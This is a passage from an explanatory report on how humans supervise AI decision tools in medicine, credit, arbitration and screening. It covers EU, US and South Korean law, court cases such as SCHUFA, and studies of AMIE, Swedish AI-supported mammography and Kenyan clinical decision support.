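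Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, but it let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the scores can't improve sentencing if they aren't allowed to change any sentences.

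Oversight can also let an organisation take credit for an algorithm and avoid blame for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When people criticised the algorithm, the service described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work.

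Green argues that even perfect oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, so better supervisors would not fully resolve this objection. Suppose a hospital used AI to rank cancer patients by how cheaply it could treat them. Even if careful oncologists corrected every error in the ranking, the hospital would still be putting the patients who cost least to treat first, and it could then point to its expert supervision.

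Green doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to justify this in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval through a public process. How much the algorithm may do should depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
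|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

The violinist's case involves both kinds of decision. Estimating her chance of relapse needs little discretion, so a well-tested program could do it largely by itself. Green warns that too much human involvement in such tasks could make the results worse. Choosing whether to take the drug needs a lot of discretion, so people should make that choice even if the program is excellent.

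Green's objection is therefore compatible with giving an expert the final say on treatment, but not with using the expert as an excuse to install a program that nobody has shown to be good enough.

### When there is no expert

All four arguments assume that an expert is available, but the lung cancer program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose because, as Matthias observed in 2004, nobody would need the machine if an expert could accompany every one.

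Experts can also be scarce in rich countries. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes John Pandolfino, an acid reflux specialist at Northwestern University in the US. His patients often waited weeks for an appointment, and many turned out not to need a specialist. Pandolfino built an AI system that questions patients and sends the milder cases to other providers, so that those with worrying symptoms can see him sooner. If he had to review every milder case himself, he would lose much of the time the system saves.

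The harm from waiting for an expert has to count against the benefits of supervision, because accountability and the ability to contest a decision are worth little to a patient who never gets a diagnosis. In the trial of automated eye exams, most of the young people whom the clinic referred to a specialist still hadn't had an exam six months later.

The objection is weaker for the violinist. She will meet clinical staff anyway, because someone has to give her the drug and watch for side effects, and an oncologist in another city could talk to her by video. But delaying her treatment by several months to wait for that conversation might do more harm than deciding without an oncologist. Scarcity could also become a permanent excuse for reserving oncologists for patients who can pay and leaving everyone else with AI alone.

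One way to use scarce experts better is to give them only some of the cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose this for radiology in an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes. They think that radiologists who work alongside AI often don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves, and they suggest three ways to separate the roles:

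- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Each case goes to the AI, to a radiologist or to both, depending on how complex and how clear it is.

According to Radiology Today, Rajpurkar considers the third, the *case allocation model*, the most promising. Under this model, an AI system might clear the normal scans by itself and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes first, and Rajpurkar says no AI can yet handle the full range of routine work.

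Allocation gives experts more time for the cases they see, but it makes deciding who gets an expert a high-risk decision. If the AI misses a patient's tumour, no radiologist sees the scan. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, someone could still be held responsible for that mistake if they understood the system's limits when they chose which scans it could clear. But the patient wouldn't know to contest the result, so the hospital would have to look for such errors itself, for instance by having radiologists recheck a random sample of cleared scans.

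For the violinist, it would make sense to divide decisions between AI and people by the kind of decision as well as the difficulty of the case. AI could estimate her risks and perhaps clear her routine follow-up scans. She and an oncologist would decide about the drug, however confident the AI was, because its confidence applies to its predictions of what will happen to her, not to which outcome she would rather risk.

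## What does the law require of human supervisors?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to supervise high-risk AI, but it rarely requires anyone to approve each decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Some US state laws go further and reserve particular medical decisions for licensed professionals.

### What the AI Act says a supervisor must be able to do

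The AI Act divides its duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
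- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop with a button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to see a case before the AI's output takes effect. If a program diagnoses rashes and sends out prescriptions by itself, a doctor who monitors it and can stop it may be enough to satisfy Article 14. But supervision must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a program that sets chemotherapy doses would need much closer attention.

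The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to identify people in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. But this requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the second check in cases where a false match may lead to an arrest.

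Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign supervisors who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They may decide how to organise their own staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has set out. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

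The Act doesn't require supervisors to be able to make the decision without the AI, as expert supervision would, and for many uses it is unclear how much they have to know. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person understands the system or has time to disagree with it.

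### Why these rules don't apply yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

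The regulation attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards that show companies how to comply, and to delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed starting the rules only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so the rules may take effect before all the standards are ready.

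If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a company can even keep selling new units of the same model if it lawfully sold at least one before that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that buys an existing diagnostic program in 2029 may therefore have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent supervisor, although medical device law and professional rules would still apply.

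The same regulation weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI once had to ensure their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. The duty to give supervisors of high-risk systems the necessary training is unchanged.

### The right not to be judged by a computer alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (Article 22). The GDPR cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right would not cover an automatic book recommendation.

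An organisation may still let a computer decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The human review can take place after the decision and only at the person's request. The GDPR therefore protects the ability to object, but doesn't require an expert to review every decision before it takes effect.

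The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data. If the rash program prescribed without a doctor's approval, Article 22 would probably apply, and the clinic would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Wanting to save doctors' time would not be enough.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a case that tested this, in which Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. Nobody had heard their side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber had to prove that the review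 was real, which matters because drivers can't see how the company reviews its decisions.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 would be easy to evade if the company that runs the software could say that somebody else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other businesses.

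A woman whom the court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Calculating such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

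The court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in the law, giving OQ a right to an explanation that nobody had to provide. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

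The judgment matters beyond banking because the court looked at how much influence the score had, not at who formally made the decision. If a company sent hospitals a risk score that determined which patients got a transplant, Article 22 might still apply to the company even if a doctor signed the form. But the court set no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. It accepted "almost all cases" as enough, but did not say whether a smaller share, such as 80%, would be.

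### Will the right survive?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, in a package separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

The proposal would change the contract exception. At present, if a person could make the decision just as well, this can count as evidence that automation isn't "necessary" for the contract. Turki explains that under the proposal, showing that a person could make the decision would no longer be enough by itself to prove that automation is unnecessary. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the change would have strengthened Uber's case against its drivers, because the company could have called automated fraud detection necessary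 even though its staff could have investigated. The institute represents workers' interests, but its conclusion follows fairly directly from the change.

Article 22 still applies in its original form because the proposal to change it is not law. In early 2026 a compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left out the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). That early draft doesn't guarantee that Article 22 will stay the same. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but negotiations can't begin until Parliament has settled its own. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November 2026.

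### Software that a doctor can check

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. For medical software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks instead whether a clinician can check the reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment;
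- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program reads a cancer patient's records and recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing. It may well be exempt if it shows the oncologist the blood tests and the guideline behind the recommendation, but it isn't exempt if it sets the dose on an infusion pump by itself. The rash program isn't exempt even when it only advises a doctor, because it analyses a medical image.

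The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense where there is only one good treatment, but a single answer is also easier to accept without thinking than a list the doctor must choose from.

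The FDA's guidance still treats software for urgent decisions differently, because a doctor who has to act within minutes may not have time to review the software's reasoning, even if the software shows it.

The exemption depends on what the software is designed to let a clinician do. The software doesn't become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. US law also doesn't forbid AI that decides without a doctor. The FDA authorised the automated eye test for people with diabetes after a trial of its accuracy. A developer can therefore design software that clinicians can check, or have it regulated as a device and provide evidence that it is safe and effective without that check.

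### Decisions that only a clinician may make

California reserves some decisions for people, however well the software performs. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may do so. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

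The law doesn't stop an insurer from using AI to approve a treatment without a clinician. Treating approvals more leniently than refusals is sensible, because a wrong refusal can seriously harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The law also prohibits the AI from basing its output solely on data about groups of patients, which addresses the common fear that a machine will treat an unusual patient as an average one.

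SB 1120 comes closer to requiring expert supervision than the AI Act does, because the reviewer must be able to judge the medical question. But a physician could still barely read an AI-drafted refusal before signing it, so we can't tell from the law alone whether insurers' reviewers do more than sign.

Illinois goes further for psychotherapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

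Supervision is not always enough in Illinois, where a therapist can't let a chatbot counsel a client even if they read every message afterwards. The law protects people from a poor substitute for a therapist, but it may also deprive them of a good substitute when no therapist is available. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it probably doesn't cover many people who confide in a general chatbot. Other states are more willing to experiment, and Utah has waived some of its rules to let companies test medical AI.

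### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes certain uses in healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that supply such AI or build it into their services must have people manage and supervise it. They must also plan how to manage risks, protect users and, as far as technically possible, explain the AI's results. As in the EU, the law doesn't require a person to approve each case. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

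### A clerk who almost always follows the score

Suppose a German bank buys credit scores from an agency. A clerk has two minutes for each application and can in theory lend to anyone. The clerk turns down 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score.

The SCHUFA judgment probably applies, because a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The agency's score then counts as a decision despite the clerk's signature, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions to calculate it lawfully. An applicant can also ask the agency for meaningful information about how it arrived at the score, which the clerk couldn't provide.

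If the bank calculated the scores itself, the judgment would apply less directly, because the court was worried about a gap between two companies, and here the bank would have both the score and the explanation. A court might then ask, as in the Uber case, whether the clerk had the information and authority to reach a different result. The figure of 98 refusals wouldn't be enough to answer that question, but the bank's case would be weaker if the clerk saw only the score or needed a manager's permission to ignore it.

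The bank could make the review more substantial by giving the clerk payslips, more time and a chance to talk to the applicant. It could instead accept that the computer decides, argue that this is necessary for the loan contract, and offer a human review to anyone who objects. The second option is cheaper, but it may fail under the current Article 22 if clerks could do the job just as well. The Commission's proposal would reduce that legal risk.

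From December 2027 the AI Act will add further duties, because it classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The clerk must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the system and, if they ask after a refusal, explain what part the system played. Banks can meet the duty to monitor the system by following existing financial rules on internal governance. The new duties won't apply if the scoring system was already on the market and its design hasn't changed significantly.

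### What the laws leave undefined

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. California does give insurers deadlines, generally five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but these limit how long a patient waits, and a physician could still decide in ten seconds. The FDA's guidance treats lack of time as a reason to regulate software but doesn't specify how much time a doctor needs.

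The laws are also vague about independence. Article 14 requires two people to verify a face match "separately", but it doesn't specify whether the second may see the first one's answer. It also doesn't specify whether a doctor should examine a patient before seeing the AI's diagnosis. A bank clerk with the authority to override a score may hesitate to do so if every override means a meeting with the manager, and Article 26 doesn't expressly forbid the bank from requiring those meetings.

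The AI Act also doesn't set a level of performance for supervisors, such as the share of the system's errors they should catch. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* notes that the Act clearly calls for human oversight but is much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a loan application and a brain scan need different kinds of review. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could settle some of these points. Without more specific rules, the bank decides whether two minutes is enough, and an applicant who disagrees may have to go to court.

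## How is expert supervision organised in practice?

The law mostly lets organisations decide when an expert looks at a case and what the expert sees. In practice, an expert may approve every AI proposal before it takes effect, or AI may sort cases by risk so that the most worrying ones get more experts. An expert can also decide first and have AI check for mistakes, or stay in command of an automated system throughout, as airline pilots do. These arrangements take very different amounts of expert time, and only some let the expert form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

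### The AI interviews and a doctor approves

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental AI system from Google that holds medical conversations by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, which only a doctor can release.

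Suppose a patient has had pain in her abdomen for two days. Her case goes through six steps:

1. AMIE asks about her symptoms, medical history, medicines and family. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart.
2. A second AI program checks each message before she receives it and tries to remove any advice about her own case. If she asks whether it could be cancer, AMIE acknowledges the worry but doesn't discuss the possibility.
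3. AMIE summarises what she has told it, lets her correct the summary, and explains that a doctor will see the conversation.
4. It writes a medical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to her.
5. A doctor opens the case later, on a screen that shows the conversation, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message.
6. The doctor sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation instead.

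The AI reaches its conclusions first, and the doctor then sees them next to the supporting evidence. The doctor doesn't have to be available during the interview and can review several cases in a row, but can't press on the patient's abdomen or ask another question. Some doctors who tried the system told Vedadi and colleagues they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, to a doctor early in their career, and to either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, two professions that often work under a doctor's supervision. Like AMIE, the humans could not give advice during the interview. Experienced primary care doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of doctors judged the results.

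AMIE did best on most measures. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The supervising doctors sent AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases. Each review took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Both comparisons probably make AMIE look better than it should. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* urges caution about the comparison with clinicians, because the researchers designed the workflow for AI. Doctors normally tell patients what they think as they go along, and those in the study had no training in withholding their views. The time saving comes from comparing two separate studies, and it leaves out the follow-up consultations that some patients would need. Typing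 is also slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller.

The panel judged that the doctors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in about 13. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the panel and the supervising doctors had different ideas of what makes a good note. The doctors also made changes unrelated to the diagnosis, such as adding tests or sending the patient for more urgent care.

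Seeing the whole conversation matters because the AI's note can be wrong. In one case, AMIE's note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore presented an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had little reason to disagree. But reading everything is tiring, and AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians', probably because they were considerably longer.

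### What changed with real patients

Doctors supervised AMIE much more closely when it talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people chatted with a later version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. This version could tell patients what might be wrong with them.

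A doctor was on the loop, watching every chat live over a video call. The doctor had to stop the chat if anyone was in immediate danger, the AI badly upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor received a transcript and summary of the chat, then saw the patient at the appointment, made the diagnosis and chose the treatment in the usual way.

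The supervisors never stopped a chat. Brodeur and colleagues count three chats in which a supervisor added or corrected something, including one where AMIE described a past operation as still to come. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

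These results are encouraging, but the study was small. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could plausibly be as high as 3%. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, where a mistake in the conversation might do more harm.

This form of supervision takes more expert time than an ordinary appointment, because one doctor watches the chat and another treats the patient. Treating doctors completed 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or the summary in time. In the other 44, three quarters of the answers described the material as helpful for preparing.

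AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%. A good list can help a doctor prepare, but an AI system treating patients alone would have to choose one diagnosis. The treating doctors might not have done better at that stage, since independent doctors rated the two sets of diagnoses about equally good. But they rated the treating doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

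The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off with AMIE. A larger trial at Included Health, an American healthcare provider, may be able to. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that the trial would compare AI with standard practice, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

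### An arbitrator who starts from a draft

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a similar system for legal disputes. In arbitration, the two sides let a private arbitrator, instead of a court, settle their dispute, and the arbitrator's ruling, or *award*, is binding. The association's "AI arbitrator" drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the system is available for construction disputes that began after 3 November 2025, if both sides choose it.

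Suppose a builder demands a final payment of $20,000, and the owner refuses because the roof leaks. Both sides submit their contracts, invoices and photographs. The AI summarises their claims, and each side can correct the summary. The AI then weighs the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reads the analysis and the parties' comments, changes the draft if necessary, and issues the final award. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* describes a human who "reviews, edits, challenges, and ultimately signs". An expert examines every case, as with AMIE, and the AI also judges it first.

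The parties' corrections are a useful extra check, because the owner and the builder will each look hard for mistakes that favour the other. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, points out that parties often feel an arbitrator has misunderstood their evidence or arguments, and that this step gives them a chance to put that right. AMIE's patients can also correct its summary, but most couldn't tell whether it had left out something medically important.

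The association also limits the system to disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone. This excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. It also lets the human arbitrator review everything the AI used, whereas a doctor who reviews an online chat has never seen the patient. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that the system is only for low-value cases without complex facts or law, but that the association plans to extend it to higher-value claims and other industries.

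On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures are its own and don't show how long the human arbitrator spends on each draft. The AAA also promises "100% Human Judgment", which is an exaggeration. A human makes the final ruling, but an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may reach a different result from one who starts from the evidence.

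### A second radiologist for the riskiest scans

If an expert has to approve every case, AI can save only part of the time spent on each. Another way to save time is to assign fewer experts to cases that seem safe. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need both. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists without AI.

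In the AI group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The radiologists then decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. No woman received a result from the AI alone, whereas the proposal by Rajpurkar and Topol would give AI much more autonomy by letting it clear some normal scans by itself.

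| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years if there was no next round. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers screening found, divided by the number it found or missed. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so its sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%.

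Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, roughly 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1, and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. However, the AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, and the trial didn't test these separately. Sorting explains the lower workload, but the marks may explain much of the better detection. A hospital that used the AI's scores only to cut the number of readers might not find more cancers.

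The fall in interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The trial therefore shows that removing most of the second readings did not make screening much worse by this measure, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

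AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early could save lives, or lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this view, but a small tumour that hasn't spread might also have stayed harmless.

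The risk of sorting is that a cancer gets a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined this with older mammograms from Norway. The software version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the trial's rule, the other 13% or so would have gone to a single radiologist, who might still have spotted them.

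A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of these cancers. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. The newer software mostly improved at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding. An update can also change which women get a second reader, so a hospital would need to recheck its cut-off score after each one.

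### The clinician decides first

In a different arrangement, a clinician makes the decision and AI checks it for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult in this way. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They treat patients of every age for almost any complaint.

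Suppose a clinical officer sees a man with a cold and prescribes an antibiotic. AI Consult runs in the background and checks the medical record whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It responds with one of three colours:

- green: it has found no problem, and the officer can carry on;
- yellow: it has a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read or ignore;
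- red: it has found a serious safety problem, which the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing.

An unnecessary antibiotic can trigger a red alert, which the officer must read but can override to prescribe the drug. The officer writes down a decision before seeing AI Consult's feedback, so the first idea doesn't come from the AI. If the officer makes a mistake that AI Consult doesn't flag, though, the green tick may make the officer more confident in it.

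Getting clinicians to use such advice took several attempts. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that an earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Clinicians also began to ignore red alerts when there were too many, so Penda kept them for missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, but became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history.

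Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the final version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians judged the care from the medical records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

Judging by these figures, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Most such errors remained when they had the tool. Part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping, because the physicians saw only what the clinicians had written down. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, and reminding clinicians to ask a question also reminds them to record the answer.

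It isn't clear whether the tool helped patients recover. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so the calls might not have detected a real benefit. Several of the study's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool.

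Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. During the study, the share of visits in which they initially received a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. This is encouraging, given the concern that long use of AI erodes experts' skills. It is less clear that AI Consult saves expert time, because clinicians still have to conduct the whole visit and then deal with the alerts. It therefore mainly improves the care that existing staff give.

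### A newborn unit where every item needs an answer

With AIFYA, a tool in western Kenya, the AI makes recommendations before the clinician decides. A nurse or doctor enters a newborn's weight, age and symptoms on a tablet, and AIFYA produces a checklist of recommendations for tests, diagnosis and treatment. Each recommendation links to the page of the national newborn protocols that supports it. The clinician must acknowledge, change or reject every one before continuing.

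In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked the AI's advice in 118 cases. They judged 75% of it correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect (it contradicted the guidelines or could be unsafe). Many of the problems concerned doses for extremely premature babies, who need careful adjustments for weight.

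The references were more reliable than the recommendations. Five of the 118 references were wrong, but 12 recommendations were, so at least 7 incorrect recommendations came with a correct reference. A nurse could open the reference, find the right page and still give the wrong dose. To catch the error, the nurse would have to work out what the page means for that baby.

Kuria and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the staff. About 79% considered human oversight of the AI's recommendations very or extremely important. About half said their main concern was depending on the technology too much, while 30% named the accuracy of its advice. The group was small and had never used medical AI before, but their worry is reasonable. The specialists assessed only the AI's advice, not whether staff had accepted it, so the study can't show how often the compulsory response led staff to reject a bad recommendation.

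### Two pilots and an autopilot

Some automated systems act continuously, so an expert has no single output to approve. An autopilot, for example, makes small adjustments throughout a flight while two pilots remain in command. Unlike medical AI, most flight automation follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, but people in aviation have thought harder than people in most other industries about how many supervisors a machine needs.

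When air traffic control tells a flight to climb to 34,000 feet, one pilot enters the altitude, the other checks it, and the autopilot makes the climb while both watch the instruments. If the first pilot enters 36,000 by mistake, the second has a chance to notice before the aircraft climbs too far. Either pilot can also take over by hand. The pilots make their judgement before the autopilot acts, and they supervise each other as well as the machine. A doctor who approves AMIE's messages has no colleague checking those approvals.

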